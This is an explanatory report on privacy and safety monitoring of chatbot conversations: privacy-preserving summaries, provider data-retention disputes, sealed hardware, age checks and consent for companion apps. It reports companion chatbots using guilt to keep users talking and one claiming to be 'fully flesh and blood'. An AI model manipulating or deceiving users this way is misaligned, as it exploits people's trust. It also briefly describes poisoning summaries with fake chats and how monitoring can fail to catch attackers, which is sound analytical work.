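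Even the anonymous version relies on models following instructions to omit private details, which they may sometimes fail to do. A minimum cluster size is also weak protection against someone who can open many accounts. If the minimum is 100, an attacker could write 99 fake chats that closely resemble what a particular person probably wrote, hoping that Clio groups them with the real chat and includes a detail from it in the cluster's description.

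In 2025 a team of Google researchers published Urania, a system with a similar purpose but a formal guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee compares what the system would publish with and without one person's data. For any possible result,

P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the data)

where ε (epsilon) is a number the provider chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. (Many versions, including Urania's, also allow a tiny extra probability of failure.) If ε is 1, including the data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the data included your chat could therefore become only about 2.7% sure of it after reading the results, however many fake chats they had added.

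Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it forms clusters and counts the keywords in them. A language model then writes each description from the noisy keywords, without access to the chats. The noise hides words that appear in only a few conversations. The guarantee is strongest for people who use the chatbot rarely. If it covers a single chat with an ε of 1, the limit for a person with ten chats is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which offers no useful protection. A companion chatbot would need a guarantee that covers everything one user has written.

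Such a guarantee also makes it practically impossible to catch an individual. Suppose the provider set an alarm that used only the published results, and that without a certain user's chats it would go off 0.1% of the time. If ε is 1, adding that user's chats could raise this to about 0.27% at most, even if they described an attack in detail. Better software can't change this, because the guarantee is that one person's chats barely affect the results. Summaries with differential privacy can help a provider design its filters and understand its users, but the provider needs another method to find a person planning an attack.

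### The dispute over zero data retention

Many businesses use language models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. A hospital or law firm may need this because it has promised to keep its patients' or clients' information private. Filters can still check each exchange as it happens.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required all business customers who used them to accept 30 days of retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Anthropic argued that some attacks, including espionage by foreign states and campaigns to steal data and demand a ransom, become visible only across many requests. By default, none of its employees could read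 the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open it if, for example, the software flagged something, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the businesses generally understood the security argument, but many had trouble with the data storage and with who would review the data. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. These customers wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

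In an August risk report, Anthropic admitted that its data-logging rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). OpenAI declined to follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the system as a way to find patterns across conversations while keeping the company's promise of zero data retention.

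Under this system, prompts and replies go into storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software analyses related exchanges together. If it finds a suspicious pattern, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the category of the activity and its severity. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversations in its own records and choose to send some to OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

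Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. This system also stores the text in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. Flags go directly to the customer. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its strongest models with zero data retention after all. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this temporary arrangement mainly to the customers' own internal applications.

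In August Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential" for stopping sophisticated attacks, and about three weeks later it was waiving the requirement for some customers. The two positions may be consistent, because an established bank using a model internally is probably much less dangerous than an unknown company with a new account. But the waivers suggest that commercial pressure affects what a provider considers necessary for safety.

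Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. When the software detects a threat, it creates a report without prompts or replies, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, and the customer's security team investigates. If customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company, not Anthropic, checks their text. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

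OpenAI's current developer documentation also includes Private Safety Processing and refers customers to a technical white paper. It lists two less private arrangements that OpenAI may impose on a customer that had zero data retention. The table compares the options at both companies.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers, and the customer |
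| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | The customer, and OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps what its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff, and the customer |

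OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. Honest customers can then stop sending sensitive text, but dishonest customers get the same warning.

### What customer-held storage protects

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves a copy of the text in the customer's cloud account, where a hacker or a court may be able to get it. Under the old form of zero data retention, the provider's copy soon disappeared. Anthropic therefore overstated the case when it said the new system gave customers "complete privacy", as reported in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many banks and hospitals would have kept their own records anyway, but other customers now have a new collection of sensitive text to protect. Gogia argues that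 zero data retention only moves the burden of keeping evidence rather than removing it.

The customer also has to trust the provider's software. Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored text, but the customer must let the monitoring system decrypt that text to check it for attacks. The customer then has to rely on the provider's word, or on an audit, for assurance that the system sends out only what it should.

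The two companies' designs suit different threats. If a criminal has stolen a bank's password, the bank is a victim and its security team should receive Anthropic's flag. If the customer itself is planning the attack, the same flag warns the suspect that the activity has been detected. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply under the temporary arrangement, and it can screen customers before admitting them. OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better because OpenAI itself receives a signal, but its staff must then decide whether to cut off the customer without seeing what the customer did.

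Neither design protects employees much, because under both the employer holds the text and receives the alert. Someone who asks an office chatbot about a medical condition may care much more about hiding it from a manager than from a stranger at OpenAI.

### Sealed hardware

A provider can also use confidential computing, which means running the chatbot and its safety checks on hardware designed so that the provider can't see inside. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Before sending a message, the user's app requests proof of which program is running. In a step called remote attestation, the processor returns a digital fingerprint of the program, signed with a key built into the chip. If the fingerprint matches a published version, the app sends the message, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

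Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds systems of this kind. The abstract of a talk by Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that these systems can support strong safety checks without people routinely reading users' data, and that outsiders can audit them more easily than a company's policy.

Consumers can already use such services. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, runs open models on sealed hardware and encrypts saved chats with keys that stay with the user. Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages, and in 2026 used it for Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta's chatbot. Private Processing sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's internet address, and uses anonymous credentials to show that a request comes from a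 real WhatsApp user without revealing which one.

These designs limit what a provider can do about abuse. The model can still refuse a request, and a filter inside the sealed hardware can block a reply. But if the provider can neither read the chats nor tell who wrote them, it can't review a threat, ban its author or call the police. It can slow down someone trying hundreds of variations of a prompt by limiting how many requests each credential allows. These services resemble AI Dungeon's walls approach, except that hardware, as well as policy, prevents staff from reading chats.

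Sealed hardware doesn't rule out monitoring, though. A program inside it could check a user's whole history, run a second and third check, and release a signal only if all three agreed. The provider could even write the program to release the relevant exchange to a reviewer if the result passed a very high threshold. Remote attestation would let outsiders confirm that the hardware was running this program.

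Users would still have to know what the program does. A provider has good reason to keep its classifier secret, because attackers could practise against a published copy, but then users can't judge its rules. One solution is to publish the part of the program that controls what leaves the hardware and keep the classifier private. If the published part can send only one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity, users know that no sentence from their chats can get out through it, though they still don't know which sentences might set off a signal.

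Frequent updates make this harder. A provider may need to change its classifier within hours of discovering a new attack, and each change produces a new fingerprint that someone should check. Tetali lists updates as a challenge, along with incidents, appeals and the question of whom the user still has to trust. If a sealed system goes wrong, engineers can't open the affected chats to see what happened.

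The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed systems based on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is of little use to a distant hacker, but the provider or its cloud company has that access. Sealed hardware therefore protects well against curious employees and most thieves, but less well against a determined provider or cloud company.

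### Checks on the user's own device

A check that runs on the user's phone can follow a long conversation without sending the text elsewhere or reporting anyone. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones, for example, listens for patterns typical of fraud as a call develops and warns the user if it finds them. Google says the phone neither records the conversation nor sends it to the company.

Monitoring on the user's own device works when the user wants the warning. A companion app, for example, could run a small model on the phone that notices when someone's messages have grown more hopeless over several weeks and suggests calling a friend. Nobody else would need to know. Such a warning is much less useful against someone planning to hurt another person, since the user can ignore it or switch it off.

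In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to report users who uploaded known child abuse images to its online storage. The iPhone would compare each photo with fingerprints of those images before uploading it. After about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the matching photos and have an employee look at them. The threshold was meant to make false reports extremely rare. Critics objected that once the mechanism was on every phone, governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Scanning private chats for threats on users' phones would raise the same objection and produce far more false alarms.

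Users can also avoid the provider by running an open model on their own computer. No company then stores or scans the conversation, but none can intervene either, and technically skilled users can remove the model's own safeguards. The best models are also too large for an ordinary laptop.

### Signals that nobody can check

A category and a severity level reveal far less than a full chat, but a label such as "self-harm, severe" may reveal the most private fact in it. With the error rates and base rate used earlier for suicidal planning, such a label attached to a named person would be correct about 57% of the time, so an employee who saw it would learn that the person was probably considering suicide.

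For threats of violence, the signal would usually be wrong. In the earlier example, two automated checks left about 810 real threats and 10,000 harmless conversations, and human reviewers cleared all but 200 of the harmless ones. If the reviewers saw only the label "violence, severe" for each of these 10,810 conversations, they couldn't tell a novelist from an attacker. The provider could then ban everyone, ignore everyone or ask each user to share the conversation.

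A bank that wants to appeal can have its security team investigate and send the relevant text to OpenAI, but an individual user has no such team. The provider could show that user the flagged passage and let them choose between sharing it and accepting a restriction. This has the same weakness as reading chats only on appeal, because people who are ashamed of what they wrote may refuse to share it, and so may someone planning an attack. A signal alone therefore can't replace human review when another person's life may be at risk.

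Signals also make the classifier hard to improve, because the provider, like Latitude, sees only the mistakes that users choose to share. Users who are confident they did nothing wrong will be more likely to share them.

Even zero data retention has an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images. OpenAI scans every uploaded image and keeps any that a classifier flags as possible abuse for a person to review, whatever privacy arrangement the customer has. Reporting someone for such a crime based only on a classifier's output would be hard to defend. But patients may send photos like the one that led Google to report a father, so a medical app that promises zero data retention should tell them about this exception.

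### Which protections consumers can get

Ordinary users get few of these protections from the largest providers. OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is designed for eligible businesses and developers. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for people with personal Claude accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

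A companion app that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic might qualify as a business customer. Its users would gain some protection from the model's maker, but the app's own company would hold the text and could read it. If the app advertises zero data retention, that might therefore be true only of OpenAI and not of the app's company.

Providers have some good reasons for treating businesses differently. A business has signed a contract, has usually gone through an approval process, and can investigate its own alerts. Anyone can open a free account under a false name. If the provider sent alerts about such an account only to its user, it would be warning the suspect.

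These reasons justify keeping some way to investigate consumers who may hurt others, but not storing every consumer's chats where staff could open them. A provider could hold deleted and temporary chats in encrypted form for the short time that monitoring needs them, and let only a sealed program read them. If the program found signs of suicidal thoughts, it could make the chatbot's next reply more careful without notifying staff. If it found a credible threat to someone else, it could release the relevant exchange to a reviewer and record the release in a log that the user could see later. Users would have to accept that a stranger might still read a few of their messages, and the provider would have to pay for the hardware and for independent inspections. Most of the parts already exist in products for businesses or in services such as Confer, but the largest chatbot providers haven't combined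 them for consumers who use ChatGPT or Claude.

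## Adults who use companion chatbots: restriction, self-censorship and consent

A sealed program that almost never shows anyone a chat would still check what adults say in private. Someone who has hurt nobody and doesn't plan to may object to this checking, or to a companion chatbot that refuses to talk about sex, death or revenge.

### The case for leaving adults alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that society may force a competent adult to do something, or stop doing it, only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason, though friends may still argue and plead. Mill excluded children from this principle. He put thought and feeling first among the liberties it protects, and a confession to a chatbot comes close to pure thought and feeling.

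Mill accepted that words can do harm. He wrote that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A violent fantasy typed to a companion chatbot doesn't reach a mob, but it becomes more dangerous if the chatbot helps turn it into a plan, which is a reason to restrict the chatbot's reply.

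The American law professor Neil Richards argues in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need to be free from surveillance while they read, think and try out ideas on someone they trust. New ideas are often half-formed or embarrassing, in his view, and people who feel watched keep to safe ones, even if nobody is punished. His argument therefore applies mainly to monitoring, unlike Mill's principle, which counts mainly against filters and bans.

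Neither argument obliges a company to sell erotica, just as a bookshop doesn't have to stock it. But users usually can't move their companion to another provider, whereas a reader can buy the same novel elsewhere.

One reply is that some users become dependent. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. People chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Mill would have let adults take this risk. He refused to let them sell themselves into slavery, because that would use freedom to give freedom up, but dependence on an app is far from slavery. A provider can also reduce dependence without monitoring anyone, for example by making the chatbot flatter people less.

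A better reply is that the product itself may manipulate its users. In another 2025 study, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 replies from six popular companion apps to a user saying goodbye. Roughly two-fifths of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. Some companions also deny being software. In November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several of them whether they were human, and a chatbot on Nastia answered that it was "fully flesh and blood". Some of the other answers came from characters such as Oscar Wilde, whose users presumably knew they were role-playing, but the Nastia reply is harder to excuse. Phillips argues in *The Ticker Tape* that companion services amount to experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part.

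If a company shapes what its users want, letting them use its product without interference may not make them freer. This is a reason to control what the chatbot writes, but it doesn't justify inspecting users' messages, and a company that manipulates people is poorly suited to protect them.

Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, an official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Suicidal people do want to die at that moment, but the wish often passes. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many of them decades later. Stopping someone for a night may therefore serve what they will want for the rest of their life. Unlike Mill's official, however, a chatbot company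 has to monitor everyone's private conversations to find the person in danger.

When a user may hurt someone else, Mill's harm principle supports intervening, and the dispute is about how strong the evidence must be. Other people also have a privacy interest in these chats, because users tell companions about things like a friend's abortion or a former partner's illness, and those people never agreed to let a company store the information. This is a reason for the provider to keep less and read less.

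### Whether being watched changes what people say

Richards's argument depends partly on the factual claim that people censor themselves when they feel watched. The best-known evidence comes from studies of what people did online after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency collected. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects before and after the revelations, using more than 81 million page views, and found a significant drop. Press reports put the drop at about 20% for articles related to terrorism. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches in 41 countries and found fewer searches for terms that were personally sensitive or might interest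 a government.

Both studies recorded what people did, which is better evidence than what people say they would do. But both compared behavior before and after a major news story, so other changes in the news may explain part of the drop. They also don't show how surveillance affects a long private conversation.

Festic and colleagues ran an experiment with 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, each person received up to 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. The researchers randomly varied whether each prompt mentioned data surveillance. For example, one article reported on new abortion bans in American states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because their data might be used against them.

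After reading about surveillance, the same people were slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online than at other times, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%. If 80% of people would normally answer such a question, a 23% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 75%.

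The estimated effect varied widely between people. For opinions, it ranged from a drop of about half a point to a slight rise. Participants who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles weren't consistently less comfortable overall, so the effect may fade quickly. It also doesn't always appear. Festic and colleagues mention an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour.

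The closest evidence on human review is from 2014, before modern chatbots, when Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to Ellie, an on-screen interviewer that asked about their mental health. New Statesman (2014) reported that the researchers told some of the 239 participants that Ellie was fully automated and others that a person in another room was controlling it. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*, those who believed Ellie was automated were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. This supports the idea that people confide in software partly because they think no person is listening. However, having someone listen to a whole interview is very different from having a small chance that a reviewer will open a chat later.

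Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether a chatbot's claims about its memory affect how people feel about confiding in it. Participants recruited online had two conversations on separate days, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. For half of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a stranger and said it would remember nothing. For the others, it introduced itself as a companion that would remember everything and get to know them. When the loneliness conversation came first, people were more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When the hobbies conversation came first, that difference was not significant, and people enjoyed the companion more. A user who has spent months with a companion may therefore worry less about its memory than a new user does.

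The researchers logged everything people told the forgetful stranger so they could fix technical problems and count words, though they didn't read it. So the participants' comfort depended on the promise to forget rather than on what the system stored.

Many people confide in chatbots even though they doubt that their chats are private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. In a June 2026 survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Neither survey shows what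 people chose not to tell chatbots.

One reason may be that people rarely think about privacy while they are busy with something else. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said that a panel that appeared when they tried to send personal details had made them more careful about what they told chatbots. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students work through tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. At first the students showed little concern for privacy. In a second session, a similar panel appeared whenever they tried to send details such as a name or an address, and they began to remove or disguise them. Both studies are tiny, and the ten students were handling invented data, which people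 probably guard less closely than their own.

Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality makes chatbot users censor themselves. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells some users of a real companion chatbot that staff may read flagged chats, then compares what they write over the following weeks with what users who were told nothing new write. Nobody seems to have measured whether suicidal users hold back either, which matters most for safety. A provider could find out by showing a clear notice about human review to a random group of users some weeks before showing it to everyone else, and comparing how often each group mentions subjects such as illness or suicide. It could use summaries like Clio's so that nobody has to read the chats.

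Existing studies suggest that monitoring has a small average effect on self-censorship, but a much larger one for some people. They also suggest that people censor themselves only when something reminds them they are being watched. A provider that hides its monitoring well may therefore have very candid users, so their candour doesn't show that the monitoring is harmless or that they accept it.

### What happened when Replika changed

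Restricting what a companion may say can hurt its users even if nobody reads their chats. Replika, an American app, lets people create a companion that can act as a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. Subscribers could also use it for erotic role-play until February 2023. The company removed this feature for users everywhere after Italy's data-protection authority acted against it over minors' access to sexual content. Companions that had always joined in the role-play now answered "let's change the subject".

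The company gave users no warning. Many wrote that they felt sexually rejected and heartbroken, and the moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify them by emotion.

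| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with words suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. It hadn't risen at the same time of year in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused most of the increase. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. Sixty expressed sadness about changes to the companion, and 40 described its total loss.

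These figures are better evidence of grief and anger than of illness. The 3,784 people who posted were a tiny, self-selected part of Replika's 2.5 million users, and those who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Nobody examined the users, and a phrase such as "I feel alone" isn't a diagnosis. When the researchers read 100 posts connected with serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned one. They acknowledge that the Reddit data can't establish causation.

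They therefore ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, who imagined an update that left their companion cold and uninterested. On a scale from 0 to 100, these users rated how much they expected to mourn at about 51, compared with 8 for users who imagined no change. The rating fell to 39 when users had the option to return to the old version. In another experiment, people imagined an improved companion that could talk to thousands of users at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Their average rating was 40. Reactions to a real change may be stronger or weaker than these imagined ones, but the results suggest that people also grieve over changes the company considers improvements.

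Later changes have caused similar distress. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research on 30 disruptions at companion services. Anxiety, stress and suicide-related language all increased in Reddit posts immediately after the disruptions.

A provider that tightens a companion chatbot's filter is therefore also changing someone's companion. A new rule against sexual role-play may be justified, but the provider should decide on it before launch if possible. Otherwise, it should give users notice and explain the change outside the conversation, so that it doesn't seem like a personal rejection. It could also apply new rules only to new users, unless the old behaviour is dangerous.

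The same study can also support restricting companion chatbots. In a survey of 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, people felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. Someone worried about dependence might see this as a reason to prevent such relationships from forming, but it is a weak reason to end one suddenly.

### OpenAI's promise to treat adults like adults

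Adult Replika users lost a feature because the company couldn't reliably keep children away from it. OpenAI has tried to separate adults from minors. In September 2025 Altman wrote that the company's internal motto was "Treat our adult users like adults". ChatGPT wouldn't flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asked. Teenagers would get stricter rules, and software would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. If in doubt, OpenAI would treat the user as under 18.

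In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI then delayed the feature twice. It told Axios that it still believed in treating adults like adults but had higher priorities (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors opposed it (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). Critics feared that the feature would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content (Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). OpenAI wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)). It doesn't seem to have revived the plan since.

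OpenAI has been introducing age prediction around the world since January 2026, but adults have not been given the freedom that was supposed to come with the age checks. Waiting for research before allowing erotic conversations with a chatbot is still reasonable, because nobody knows how they would affect hundreds of millions of people.

In October 2026 OpenAI also announced limits that it says apply "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past attacks and the people who carried them out, even if the details are easy to find elsewhere. It won't reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, and will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask about the effects on victims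 and about warning signs.

A good argument for such a rule is that some mass killers have studied earlier ones and tried to outdo them. A chatbot can also do more than a library, because it can compare many attacks and answer follow-up questions. But anyone can still read news reports and official inquiries, so the rule probably prevents little. It also affects criminology students, journalists and survivors who want to understand what happened to them. The October rule applies whatever an adult's purpose is, whereas Altman took purpose into account in his example of a story about suicide.

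Ignoring the user's purpose helps protect privacy, because ChatGPT doesn't have to judge whether the person asking is a historian or a future killer, and nobody has to investigate. A fixed rule about replies can therefore restrict adults more than monitoring does while intruding on them less. Another of OpenAI's October measures gives up part of this advantage. If ChatGPT ends several chats because a user seems fixated on violence, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. This requires keeping a record of the chats ChatGPT ended, and the pause also cuts the user off from a possible confidant.

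### Why proving adulthood costs privacy

Age prediction itself involves monitoring users. In January 2026 OpenAI said that the signals it uses to predict age include how long an account has existed, what times of day the user is active, their usage patterns and their stated age. The system now keeps checking new signals, so it can move an adult into the teenage version at any time.

OpenAI treats doubtful cases as minors, accepting more mistakes about adults in order to miss fewer teenagers. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a tenth of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are under 18, and the system catches 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. The system would put 108 million minors and 54 million adults in the teenage version, so a third of the people there would be adults. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't promised to include the real error rates in its new safety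 report, although publishing them would reveal nothing about any individual.

Misclassified adults can confirm their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Altman admitted in 2025 that asking for ID was "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile. An ID or a photo of a user's face can link their real identity to an account they may have opened under a false name. For a user who has told a companion chatbot about an affair, that link may be worse than the restrictions. If the check unlocks sexual content, it can also create a record that a named person asked for such content.

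Identity documents are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent the photos to appeal against decisions about their age, much as a ChatGPT user whose age was misjudged might.

Better methods let a provider confirm that a user is an adult without learning who they are. A bank or government office that already knows someone's age can issue a digital certificate to their phone. The phone then proves to the chatbot's provider that its owner is over 18, without revealing a name or date of birth. With suitable cryptography, the bank doesn't learn which service asked for the proof, and the provider can't link it to one the user gave elsewhere. Teenagers could still borrow an adult's phone, and adults without a smartphone or official documents would need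 another method.

Many protections, such as a rule against companion chatbots manipulating users who try to say goodbye, also don't require age checks, because they should probably apply to adults as well as children.

### What an adult could choose

Adults want different things from a companion chatbot, so no single setting suits them all. A novelist may want fewer refusals and not mind if software scans the manuscript, while someone going through a divorce may accept a more restrictive chatbot if nobody can read the chats. A provider could offer several settings.

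| Choice | What the user gains | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Content settings | Sexual or violent fiction with fewer refusals | The provider needs proof of age and learns the user's preferences |
| A private mode with stricter filters | Nobody at the provider reads the chats | More refusals, and nobody can warn a possible victim |
| A nominated contact | Help from someone the user trusts | False alerts, or a contact who turns out to be unsafe |
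| Monitoring only for a few published categories | Less fear that an odd or shameful chat will lead to a review | Software still scans everything, and the provider could extend the list |

Content settings need some fixed limits, because a working bomb recipe is dangerous even in violent fiction that an adult has chosen to read. Within those limits, a setting is a better guide to what a user wants than a classifier's guess. The provider should store the setting only with the account and not treat it as a sign of danger. Cautious people would leave it off if turning it on made them more likely to be flagged.

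A private mode would have AI Dungeon's weakness, since people planning violence could choose it too. Strict filters on everything would also be hard on a survivor who wants to write about abuse in private. The provider could instead apply strict filters only to instructions that would work in real life, and milder ones to feelings and fiction.

OpenAI's plan for a trusted contact, announced in April 2026, fits Mill's principle well because users decide for themselves who should hear about a crisis. Someone who knows that their judgement fails during a depression can decide while they are well. But even the fairly accurate classifier in the earlier example would send many contacts a frightening message about someone who wasn't planning suicide. A human reviewer could prevent some of these mistakes, but only by reading the chat.

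The chatbot could instead ask, "Would you like me to message your sister?" This needs no reviewer, and the user can correct a mistake at once. If the user doesn't answer or seems to be in immediate danger, the provider could send a short message that only asks the contact to get in touch. Users should also be able to change the contact easily, because they may come to fear a husband they once trusted. It would be safer to let the change take effect immediately. A waiting period would stop someone from removing a contact during a crisis, but it would be dangerous for someone escaping abuse.

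Limiting monitoring to a few published categories would probably help the most people, because it requires nothing from them. These might include credible threats to other people's lives, the sexual abuse of children, and help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If an adult expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could give a better reply and message an emergency contact if the user had chosen one, but staff wouldn't review the conversation. Under this policy, some people without a contact will die whom a stranger's intervention might have saved. Nobody knows how many, or how many others will speak more openly because they don't fear an intervention. A provider could defend letting staff review conversations when users are in immediate danger, provided that it told users in advance.

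The provider should also promise not to use the scans for anything else. Users can't check this themselves, so the promise needs an outside auditor or software like the sealed programs described earlier.

### Whether an attached user can really consent

All these choices depend on consent, which users often give without knowing much about what they are accepting. Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 invented cases in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. People found sharing more acceptable if they had agreed to it, or if the chats were anonymous or had personal details removed. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect, even though the purposes included fighting terrorism and assessing mental health. Providers therefore shouldn't assume that users will accept monitoring just because it is for safety.

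Attachment makes consent harder to judge. Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion chatbot for two years, and the company announces that staff may now read any chat about self-harm. She can accept the new rule or lose the companion. Judging by the reactions to Replika's change, losing it could feel like losing a partner, so pressing "I agree" is weak evidence that she finds the rule acceptable. The company also helped create the attachment that makes it so hard for her to refuse.

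The companion could pressure her too. A chatbot that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye could also ask, "Don't you trust me?" Even without such tricks, a request in the companion's own voice would make a legal decision feel like a favour to a friend.

Adults who are attached to a companion chatbot can still consent to some things. People marry, lend money and change jobs because of strong feelings, and the law generally respects their decisions. If a provider treated attachment as incapacity, it could overrule the adults who care most about the companion in the name of protecting them. Attachment is a better reason to put duties on the company than to take choices away from the user.

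The most useful test of consent is whether a user who refuses can keep the same companion, with its memories and personality. A provider can easily offer this for optional uses such as training, advertising or reading chats to improve the product. It can't do so for monitoring that protects other people, so it should describe that monitoring as a condition of the service, not a free choice.

New users can consider such a condition before they become attached, so the provider should explain it at the start, in a plain notice outside the conversation. If it later wants to monitor more, it could apply the new rule only to future chats, give existing users several months to decide, and let those who leave take their chats and the companion's description with them. Another company's model wouldn't reproduce the companion exactly, but users who left would lose less. Replika's users, by contrast,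 first learned of the new policy when their companions changed the subject.

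## Laws that require monitoring, laws that limit it, and what users are told

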